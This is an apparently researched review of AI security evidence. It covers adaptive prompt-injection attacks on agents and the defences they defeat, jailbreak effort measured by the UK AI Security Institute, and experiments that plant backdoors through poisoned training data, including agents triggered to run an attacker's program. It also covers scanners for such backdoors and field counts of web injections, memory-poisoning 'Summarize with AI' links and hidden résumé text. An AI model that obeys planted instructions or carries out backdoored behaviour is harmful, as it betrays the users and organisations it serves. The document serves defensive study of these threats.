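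Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an automated attacker out of 16 AI agents in eight teams. Each agent proposed a text, received a score for how close the target had come to the desired command, and tried again. The agents posted notes for their teammates and could see the best texts any agent had found so far. They started with strategies that had worked on an older model. In each of the 100 test scenarios, each agent had up to 20 tries, for a total of up to 320.

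The most resistant target, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the first 150 tries in 87 percent of scenarios and all 320 in 66 percent. The attacking agents in that test also ran on Gemini 4 Argon. The three open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each withstood all 320 tries in only 1 percent of scenarios.

The repetition formula can understate the danger. If tries 151 to 320 had been no more effective than the first 150, Gemini 4 Argon should have resisted the attacks in at least 74 percent of scenarios. It resisted them in 66 percent, presumably because the agents were learning from their failures and from one another.

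The attacker's ability made a large difference. When weaker Gemini models ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon withstood the first 150 tries in every scenario. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted in 79 percent of scenarios when the attacker used Gemini 3.6 Flash, but in only 31 percent when the attacker used Gemini 4 Argon. An agent that a company installs and never changes can therefore become less secure as attackers get better models, and a security certificate based on last year's tests may no longer be accurate.

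Several design choices probably raised the success rates. The researchers switched off the filters that normally surround Gemini, and they gave the attacker precise scores that a real target would not provide. They also chose harmless goals, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a task about booking a tutor, to test whether a model would follow a stranger's instruction at all. A model might refuse a plainly criminal instruction. Kurakin and colleagues reply that an attacker can build a crime from innocent-looking steps, such as listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals, which together amount to ransomware.

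In a smaller test under conditions closer to normal, the researchers attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in AgentDojo with its usual external defences switched on. Using GLM-5.3 as the attacker and allowing 25 queries, they succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios, while a publicly available attack tool succeeded in 2. The attacks still work, but the near-total success against some models in the main test would be a poor estimate of the success rate against a well-defended product.

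### Prompts, training and filters

A defender can try to stop an injection before the model reads it, make the model less likely to obey it, or limit what happens if the model does obey. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences of the first two kinds, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. The creators of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero. The research team, which included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, revised its attacks in response to each defence. These adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

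The simplest defences only add wording to the context. One marks out the trusted text and tells the model to focus on it, and another repeats the user's request after the outside material. In AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1 percent of the time, but attacks found by an automated search for better wording succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. The successful text often presented the attacker's action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this, because the model treats the attacker's action as part of carrying out that request.

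Developers can also train the model itself, by showing it many examples of injections and rewarding it for ignoring them. Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, failed against 2 percent of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo and 96 percent of the adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image classifiers, where training on a fixed collection of adversarial examples also gave little protection against new ones. Generating new attacks throughout training did help the classifiers, but it takes more computing power.

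Developers can still make models more resistant. Against the same strong attacker and over the same 150 tries, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted in 3 percent of Kurakin and colleagues' scenarios and Gemini 4 Argon in 87 percent. The two models differ in more than their security training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from that training. Training also has a drawback that customers can notice. The models that Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned followed fewer legitimate instructions.

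Filters are separate programs, usually small language models, that read incoming text and block anything that looks like an injection. They are popular because a company can add one without changing the main model. Nasr and colleagues tested four, giving their search for attacks access to each filter's verdict and confidence score. Their attacks got past Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor more than 90 percent of the time, and PIGuard 71 percent of the time.

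Many of the texts that got through read like dull office policy. A filter strict enough to catch them would also stop genuine messages, and these filters already raised more false alarms than the other defences. Even with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, an assistant that reads 200 emails a day would lose two real ones. Combining several filters did not solve the problem.

Nasr and colleagues nonetheless recommend filters as one part of a defence, because filters stop careless and opportunistic attackers. The researchers tested whether a defence could fail, not how hard it would be to defeat, and their own attackers had ample computing power and detailed feedback. A criminal who never learns why his email had no effect is in a weaker position. But people did well even with limited feedback. In a contest the researchers held with more than 500 participants, the participants together beat every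 scenario in a selected set, while the automated search beat 69 percent of them.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a separate study in which adaptive attacks defeated all eight defences tested. The paper extends adaptive attacks to agents that browse the web, letting an attacker redesign a pop-up for up to ten rounds after seeing how the defended agent reacts.

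The gap between results on fixed and adaptive tests matters more for security rules than any single percentage. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke would have met a rule requiring a low success rate against a published list of attacks. Requiring adaptive testing would be more useful, but regulators would have to specify how skilled the testers must be and how long they should try.

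### Designs that keep plans away from untrusted data

Some researchers accept that a model will sometimes follow planted instructions, and design the software so that this does little harm. In CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, one model makes the plan and another reads the outside material. If an architect asks the firm's assistant to send the latest floor plan to the client named in the meeting notes, the planning model receives only this request. It writes a short program that opens the notes, extracts the client's address, finds the floor plan and sends it. The second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns an address.

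A hostile sentence in the notes can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads it. It might still cause the second model to return the attacker's address. The software therefore records where each piece of data came from and checks that record against a policy before acting. The policy might allow drawings to go only to addresses in the firm's contact list. Ordinary code enforces the policy, so persuasive wording doesn't weaken it, but the protection depends on someone writing a sensible policy for every kind of action.

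The main drawback is less flexibility, because the planning model cannot plan a task that depends on what an email says. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call such tasks context-dependent in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*. They reviewed 78 papers and found that existing tests mostly leave these tasks out and spell out the whole job in the user's request. As a result, any design that ignores what the agent reads looks better in these tests than it is.

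Wang and colleagues built a test that includes such tasks and tried eight defences on it, ranging from text filters to systems that check each action. None was trustworthy, useful and fast at the same time. Some of the defences that controlled the agent's actions used up to three times as much computing as running the agent undefended, and others refused so early that the agent became useless for complex work. The text-based defences used less computing but failed against more sophisticated attacks.

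Separating instructions from data also does not stop attackers from forging the data. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) disguised attackers' text as trusted information, such as the name of an email's sender. These attacks succeeded up to 50 percent of the time against defences that had kept the success rate of planted instructions below 1 percent.

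### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler limit for companies that can't rebuild their agents. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, usually with a person approving its actions. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta, but the third property is broader because it covers deletions and payments as well as leaks.

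Removing any of the three properties would make the assistant less useful to the architecture firm. If the assistant could read mail only from known senders, it would miss enquiries from new clients. Without access to the shared folders, it could not answer most questions about projects. Having an employee approve every outgoing message would keep the assistant's abilities intact but take up the time it was supposed to save.

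An agent can sometimes change which capabilities it has partway through a job. Meta describes one that starts by researching on the open web with no access to private data. Before it opens internal files, it permanently loses its ability to communicate. It may have read something hostile by then, but it has no way to send the files out.

Meta gives worked examples but no test results, so the case for the rule rests on the reasoning that an agent with no way to send a file out cannot be tricked into leaking it, however the attack is worded. This protection depends on the controls that enforce the rule, and Meta acknowledges that a user may approve a dangerous action without reading the warning. Requiring approval also suits background agents poorly, because constant interruptions would defeat their purpose. The rule also does not prevent lesser harms, such as planted text that makes the assistant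 give the architect false information.

Because the rule covers only a single session, it leaves another gap for assistants with memory. A stranger's email could plant a false note in the assistant's memory during one session, and the assistant could rely on it in a later session where it handles private files and sends mail. Each session might still appear to satisfy the rule. To close the gap, designers would have to treat notes taken from untrusted material as untrusted.

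All of these designs make the agent slower, less convenient or less capable. Customers will notice these drawbacks sooner than they notice the attacks the designs prevent, which fits the critics' view that the market undervalues security. A law requiring such designs would also impose these drawbacks on users, including the many whom nobody would have attacked.

### Jailbreaks

For jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, the UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to break a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. On requests for help with biological misuse, testers needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system with a public method, and more than seven hours to devise a new method for the later one. The institute found a jailbreak that worked across a range of harmful requests in every system it tested,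 so the improvement is in how much effort a jailbreak takes. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team (the staff who play the attacker), puts the time for one model at about five hours on biological requests, but the institute reports that the same safeguards often fail much sooner on other subjects. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported in May 2026 that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. These times are for specialists. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop an attack like the seven-hour one, but a novice can copy a published method.

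## Experiments on poisoned training data

Data poisoning happens before anyone uses the model, unlike a jailbreak or a hostile email. Experiments show that very little poisoned text can plant a simple behaviour in a fairly small model. It is much less clear that an outsider could plant a harmful behaviour in a frontier model.

### How a model learns a backdoor

To plant a backdoor, an attacker writes documents in which a chosen behaviour always follows a chosen trigger, such as a rare string of characters. The model learns this association because it helps it predict the next token. Ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the association, and the model handles them much as it would have without the backdoor. The model will therefore appear normal in tests that leave out the trigger.

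*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind at the time. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, the trigger, and several hundred random tokens. A model that learns the pairing writes gibberish whenever its input contains the trigger. Few attackers would want that, but researchers can measure it during training, before the model has learned to follow instructions.

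### The 250-document result

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

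The researchers scored each attack by how much the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the model's writing is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data. Poisoning 0.1 percent of that data, a share assumed in earlier work, would have taken about 155,000 documents. If success had depended on the share of poisoned data, an attack that took 250 documents on the smallest model's standard dataset would have taken about 5,400 on the largest model's.

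Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text. They found the same pattern when they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, whether these made up 0.1 percent or 5 percent of the data. Putting many of them in a single training step made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of successive adjustments to learn the behaviour.

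### Fine-tuning and further clean training

Fine-tuning uses far less data, and developers often buy some of it from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful questions unless a trigger followed them. They summarised the results with a formula for the attack success rate (ASR), in which *β* is the number of poisoned examples and *n* is the size of the whole dataset:

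$$\mathrm{ASR}\approx 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

With 30 poisoned examples, the formula gives a success rate of 80 percent in a dataset of 1,000 and 76 percent in a dataset of 100,000, so a hundredfold increase in data makes little difference. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas might fit equally well.

The researchers also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples produced a success rate above 80 percent, again in datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But the number needed ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model's weights. The number is therefore "near-constant" only for a given training setup.

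Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In the model with 6.9 billion weights, the success rate declined slowly, at a pace that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. In Llama, when all the poisoned examples came first, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards brought the rate close to zero. Direct correction worked faster, and after about 100 examples of German questions with English answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's backdoor worked less than 30 percent of the time. However, those examples targeted the exact behaviour the researchers had planted, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted may not have examples that target it.

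Souly and colleagues did not give their models the full training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant. Their largest model was far smaller than frontier models, and they added the poison to the data themselves.

### Backdoors that make an agent act

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour and a more realistic training process. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 percent of it poisoned. Then they used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

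One trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in an employee's ordinary request. With the file-path trigger, the largest agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 tries on 93 percent of test prompts. The rate was 52 percent for the mid-sized agent and 13 percent for the smallest. The rare string worked on only 10.5 percent of prompts, even in the largest agent. On ordinary requests without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command.

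The wording of the poison mattered as much as the trigger. The successful documents stated the rule in plain prose, such as in a note about a routine software fix. Documents that showed the attack as a conversation between a user and an assistant reached only 3 percent with the file-path trigger in the largest agent. Hu and colleagues suspect that clean training overwrites a copied pattern of conversation more easily than something the model has learned as a fact.

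This backdoor took many more poisoned documents than Souly's gibberish attack. In the data that Hu and colleagues used, 0.1 percent was about 500,000 short documents. With only 2,500 documents and the rare string as the trigger, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4 percent of prompts, down from 20 percent in the comparable run with the full amount. The researchers did not test the more effective file-path trigger with so few documents, and each result with a reduced amount comes from a single training run. Still, 250 documents should not be assumed to be enough to take over an agent.

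### When clean data makes poison stronger

Later experiments also qualify the claim that only the number of poisoned examples matters, not their share. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had one model answer everyday questions briefly while secretly favouring something, such as the United Kingdom or the Catholic Church. They deleted every answer that hinted at the preference and fine-tuned other models on the rest, and most of those models picked up the preference anyway. The attack's success depended on the share of poisoned answers rather than their number, so a dataset with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000.

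The share of poisoned data also matters when the aim is to make a model worse in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that a model's predictions on clean text worsen roughly as a power of the poisoned fraction. This kind of sabotage is harder to hide because ordinary tests can detect the loss of quality.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small open model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 similar lists to the training data, written without the German instruction for users with other names or no name. The resulting model answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned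 Michael, and never otherwise. Training on only the original 5,000 lists for the same number of steps had no such effect.

Their explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine a task (continuing numbers) with a name, so the model can't tell which of the two goes with German, and by default it credits the task. The clean lists show the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the only explanation. A simple statistical model expresses this as the fraction *L* of the hidden behaviour that comes through when the trigger appears:

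$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

Here *n<sub>p</sub>* and *n<sub>c</sub>* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent the original model's tendency not to link the behaviour to the task and to the name, respectively. With the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration (50 and 1,500), the formula gives 3 percent for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76 percent when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added. Adding unrelated clean data leaves the figure at 3 percent. Replacing the clean lists with general instructions also removed the effect in the experiment.

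A weaker version of the effect also appeared with more worrying behaviour. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of gaming a test, each with a prompt that asked for it. Under that prompt, 6.7 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful or hostile. The figure rose to 15.7 percent when well-behaved examples made up four-fifths of the data. All of these results come from fine-tuning small models, and Clarke and colleagues have not tested whether the effect occurs when developers train a large model from scratch.

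If it does, an inspector who trains a test model on only a suspicious batch of data may find nothing wrong with it. A cap on the share of unvetted data would not be reliable either, because in some of these experiments a tiny share was enough for the attack to work, and in others a moderate share had a stronger effect than a large one.

### Getting poison into the training data

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would end up in a model's training data. They sampled about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and simulated the comments to avoid disturbing real sites. Of the sampled pages, 3.4 percent had comment sections. The software that extracts a page's text kept 72 percent of the simulated comments, and 5.5 percent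 of those passed the filters for language and quality. Together, these rates imply about a 0.13 percent chance of success for a page picked at random.

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the data would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of these have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,000 comments, which is feasible with automated tools. But some sites would block the comments, and the estimate uses the filters of one openly documented dataset.

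This figure should also be combined with Souly's only with caution, because the test comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while Souly's poisoned documents were many times longer. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish attacks, but that about two-thirds of false claims survived.

Even when poisoned data gets into a training set, later fine-tuning may remove most of its effect. Graf and colleagues trained models on comments praising one company over a rival. At the highest dose, their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, favoured the chosen company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After ordinary fine-tuning, the difference was under 3 points. Fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models, but Hu's backdoor was stronger in larger models. Neither trend can safely be extended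 to frontier models.

Buying lapsed domains may be cheaper. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could replace 0.01 percent of a large image dataset this way for about 60 dollars.

### Tracing and filtering the data

A developer who records where each document came from can exclude risky sources without recognising the poison itself. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping out comments, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page saved at different times to see what strangers have added. They have not tested these measures, but removing comments should be a fairly small loss for a developer. Giving up the open web would be a much larger loss, since it supplies most of the text that models learn from. Trusted sources are not entirely safe either. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could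 manipulate up to 6.5 percent of the text in Wikipedia.

Filters vary widely in how much poisoned data they catch. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test that mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones. Most filters found none of the poisoned examples, and the best missed more than half. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents a filter for image-caption pairs that caught an average of 98.4 percent of the poisoned pairs across 19 datasets and wrongly flagged 5.4 percent of the clean ones.

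Hu and colleagues seem too pessimistic in arguing that filters need to be nearly perfect because attackers need so few documents. If a filter for text worked as well as TraceGuard, an attacker who needed 250 documents in the final data would have to plant about 15,600. But this assumes that the attacker cannot write poison that the filter systematically misses, and Draganov and colleagues wrote such poison. None of the 11 data-level defences they tried consistently stopped it, including a filter model given exact details of how the attack worked and a model that paraphrased every answer. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic likewise showed in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

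### Finding and removing a backdoor

A company that downloads a finished model usually can't inspect the training data, so it has to examine the model itself. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded several years of work on this problem. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concluded that searching for statistical oddities in the weights is fast but works poorly on large models. Working backwards to reconstruct the trigger worked better but took much more computing. The report described detection in large language models as unsolved because the number of possible triggers is so large. Models also pick up exploitable shortcuts by accident, such as associating cows with grass, which makes it harder to tell an attack from a flaw.

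Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes research towards a practical scanner for models whose weights are public. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but 13 is a small sample. A scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20 percent would still raise no false alarms on 13 models about one time in 18. The models had at most 14 billion weights. When the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, where the output varies from case to case, the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

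A scanner's task is easier if it doesn't have to find the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the trigger could also set off the backdoors it examined. In Souly's experiments, however, phrases that looked similar to the trigger mostly did not work, so an attacker may be able to make a trigger precise. A method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) never set off one model's backdoor but did find phrases closely related to its trigger, which would at least narrow an inspector's search.

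Another approach is to monitor the model's internal activity. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers who already knew the triggers could use this activity to tell prompts containing them from other prompts almost perfectly. But the internal features that detected a trigger did not always control the model's behaviour, so switching them off would not necessarily disable the backdoor.

Further training on clean data helps remove backdoors, but it is hard to know when it has succeeded. Hu's backdoors survived three stages of clean training, while some of Souly's faded almost completely. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a specialised method that does not require knowing the trigger and removed backdoors more effectively than ordinary safety training. Reese and colleagues still regard removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model as an unsolved problem. A developer who knows which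 documents were poisoned can train the model again from scratch without them, at full cost.

Because no developer can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues recommend controlling what the agent does. The software can run the agent in an isolated environment with only the permissions it needs, allow only approved commands, and ask a person to confirm risky ones. Some designs that protect agents from hostile emails would be less useful here. Keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan does not help if that model has the backdoor and the trigger is a file path in the user's own request. A rule against running programs from unknown servers would still block the attack, wherever the instruction came from.

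## Measurements and surveys of attacks on systems in use

Experiments show what a determined attacker can do to an AI system, but not how many people are trying. The critics' claim that the harm is growing depends on both. A few research teams have searched for attacks outside the laboratory, and industry bodies have surveyed companies about the attacks they have experienced. The searches found thousands of attempts, mostly by website owners, marketers and job applicants with modest aims, but much less evidence about how many attempts succeed or how much damage they do.

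### Planted instructions on the public web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for indirect prompt injections in the Common Crawl web archive. Each monthly snapshot holds 2 to 3 billion pages, so Google filtered them in three steps. Software first picked out pages containing phrases common in known injections, such as remarks addressed to any AI reading the page. Google's Gemini model then judged the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page. Finally, people reviewed the results.

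The later steps were necessary because most of the pages with these phrases were research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. But they cannot recover an injection that the first step missed because of its unusual wording. In laboratory tests, the attacks that beat strong models often looked like part of the user's task or like routine office policy. A search for well-known phrases finds crude attacks more easily than good ones, so it probably makes attackers look less skilled than they are.

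Most of what Google found was harmless or commercial. Some site owners hid jokes that would change an assistant's tone, and others wanted AI summaries to include useful context for their readers. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over their competitors. Some sites tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections aimed to steal data, and several sites carried commands to delete the files on a user's computer. Google thought these were mostly experiments or pranks by individuals, and saw little sign of the advanced data-theft techniques that researchers published in 2025.

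The archive leaves out most social media, because Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or forbid crawlers. Google plans a separate study of those sites. The archive also contains no private email or shared company files. An attacker who wanted an architecture firm's drawings would send instructions to the firm rather than post them on a public page that its AI assistant might never read. Google's study therefore covers public web pages, where injections are easiest to count, but probably misses targeted attacks.

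### A rise of 32 percent, but from what?

Google reported that malicious cases rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but it did not publish the number of cases. The number matters because chance could easily explain a rise from 25 to 33, but not one from 25,000 to 33,000. Even the larger rise might be due to a single website owner adding one line to a template that thousands of pages share. The snapshots also vary in size, and Google doesn't say whether it allowed for this.

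In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) report the kind of totals that Google left out. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases. They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches as injections. These appeared on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000, and on 285 of nearly 25 million hosts (roughly, websites).

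An assistant that opened 100 random pages a day would encounter one of these injections about every three and a half years. Real assistants don't choose pages at random, and injections were less common on the most popular sites. The count also misses injections in other languages, unfamiliar wording, and pages that show an injection only to AI agents. Even so, it makes injections look rarer than press coverage suggests. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, reporting on studies by Google and the security company Forcepoint, described the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research arm Unit 42, also describes injections observed on the web, but Khodayari and colleagues point out that neither it nor Google's study estimated how common they are.

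The injections were also highly repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues added injections found through two search engines for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387. Of these, 95 percent used one of 54 basic wordings. One wording, an instruction for the AI to write a story, appeared 1,463 times on two hosts. A decision at one site can therefore sharply change the count of injections.

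More than half of the injections in this larger set tried to make an AI system produce nonsense. About 4,100 told AI systems not to reuse personal information or copyrighted text, and about 3,100 tried to expose bots, for instance by asking any AI that filled in a form to include a particular word. Only 13 tried to obtain secrets. In the web archive, site operators had written about 81 percent of the injections. Many of these operators would say they were defending their sites against AI companies, so a rise in injections could partly reflect growing annoyance with AI crawlers.

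Many of the injections were old. Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive. Where a copy existed, 93 percent of the pages had already contained an injection three months earlier, and 66 percent a year earlier. Each snapshot therefore mostly counts long-standing injections rather than new attacks. The comparison can't show growth because it left out pages whose injections were gone by October 2025.

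These injections rarely work on a model that is only summarising a page. The researchers took 100 of them and had 13 models summarise the pages in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 percent. Another 13 percent of runs ended in errors, often because the page was too long for the model, so some of the apparent resistance was failure to read the page. The models also had no tools, and an agent that can run commands could do far more harm when it does obey.

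### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

Memory poisoning plants entries in the notes an assistant keeps between conversations. An attacker can do this with a hostile email, but according to Microsoft (2026), the attacker can also persuade the user to paste in a prompt, or supply a link that opens the assistant with a request already filled in.

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were putting such links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button opens the reader's assistant and asks for a summary of the page, but the request also tells it to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, the reader gets a normal summary and has no reason to check the saved notes. Weeks later, the assistant may favour that company when the reader asks which product to buy. If the site has a comment section, the assistant may also give too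 much weight to strangers' comments.

Developers have worked hard on training models to ignore instructions in outside material. This defence doesn't help much against these links, because the request reaches the model as the user's own message. The software would have to treat text from a link as untrusted, or ask the user before saving anything.

Over 60 days, Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. Its summary gives the totals as "over 50" prompts and 14 industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools, marketed as a way to gain visibility in AI answers, had made the buttons easy to add. The companies had the same motive as businesses that manipulate search rankings. Regulators could reach such companies far more easily than anonymous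 criminals, because the companies have known names and addresses, and reputations to protect.

Microsoft counted attempts but gives no figures for how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry or how many recommendations changed. It says results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Still, 50 prompts could have reached a large number of people, because one button on a popular page may get thousands of clicks, which would not show up in email traffic. Microsoft calls the practice a growing trend, but it published a count for only one period.

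The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, wrongly reports that over 50 companies were implicated. That figure is the number of prompts, and it overstates the number of companies by more than half.

### Hidden text in résumés

Recruitment offers a better chance to measure manipulation, because a recruiting platform holds both honest and doctored documents. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting software company. The researchers used software to look for text that a computer can extract but a person can't see, such as white letters on a white page or one-point type. A language model then judged whether each hidden passage was an attempt at manipulation or a formatting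 accident.

This process flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1 percent. More than 90 percent of those contained only hidden keywords, such as lists of skills or phrases copied from the job advertisement. Around 140 contained instructions to the AI, or one in 1,400 of all the résumés checked. Hidden keywords were already present in résumés from 2019, before employers commonly used language models for screening, so most of what Zhang and colleagues call prompt injection is an older trick for fooling keyword searches. The trick can still mislead a language model, even one that never obeys planted instructions.

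The true rate could be higher or lower than 1 percent, although Zhang and colleagues describe that figure as a lower bound. They estimated from manual checks that 86 percent of the flagged résumés were manipulated, which would reduce the total to about 1,750. They also checked 100 résumés that two different detectors had passed, and found no hidden text. But that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 percent among the résumés that passed, and at 3 percent the detectors would have missed more cases than they found.

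The choice of detector matters even more. The researchers tested three general-purpose injection detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of them manipulated. Two detectors caught 7 or fewer of the 100. The third caught 87 but flagged nearly every résumé. A company that relied on one of these tools could report almost any level of attack, depending on which one it used.

The trend depends on whether one looks at the rate or the number of manipulated résumés. The paper's abstract says that manipulation has increased noticeably over the past one to two years. In the longer of its two datasets, the rate stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 percent until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2 percent in 2024 and fell to 0.67 percent by late 2025. In the other dataset, which begins in July 2024, the rate fell from about 1.5 to 1.0 percent, but the number of applications grew so much that the estimated number of manipulated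 résumés still increased. The researchers suspect that the rate fell because applicants became more cautious as employers learned to look for hidden text.

The study did not measure whether any of this got people hired. In a controlled test, *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that self-promotional text containing no new qualifications reliably improved an applicant's ranking when the applicants were similar and few of them used it. The advantage disappeared once many applicants used it. When applicants differed in quality, the text helped less on average but sometimes lifted a weaker candidate above a stronger one.

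### What surveys ask

Surveys can cover private systems that outsiders cannot search, but respondents can report only the attacks their companies noticed. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 87 percent of respondents identified AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025.

A World Economic Forum questionnaire asked whether each of seven risks had increased, decreased or stayed the same over the past year. Of the respondents, 87 percent chose "increased" for AI vulnerabilities, 77 percent for fraud and phishing, and 54 percent for ransomware. These percentages measure how many people saw an increase, not how large it was. Someone who thought that AI risks had grown slightly and ransomware had grown enormously would have chosen "increased" for both.

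The survey ran from late August to 1 October 2025, so its "past year" included several months of 2024 and left out the end of 2025. According to the World Economic Forum's description of its methods, 804 qualified people from 92 countries took part, including 316 chief information security officers and 105 chief executives. The rest included other executives, academics, and people from civil society and the public sector. The description does not mention random selection, so the results may not represent companies in general.

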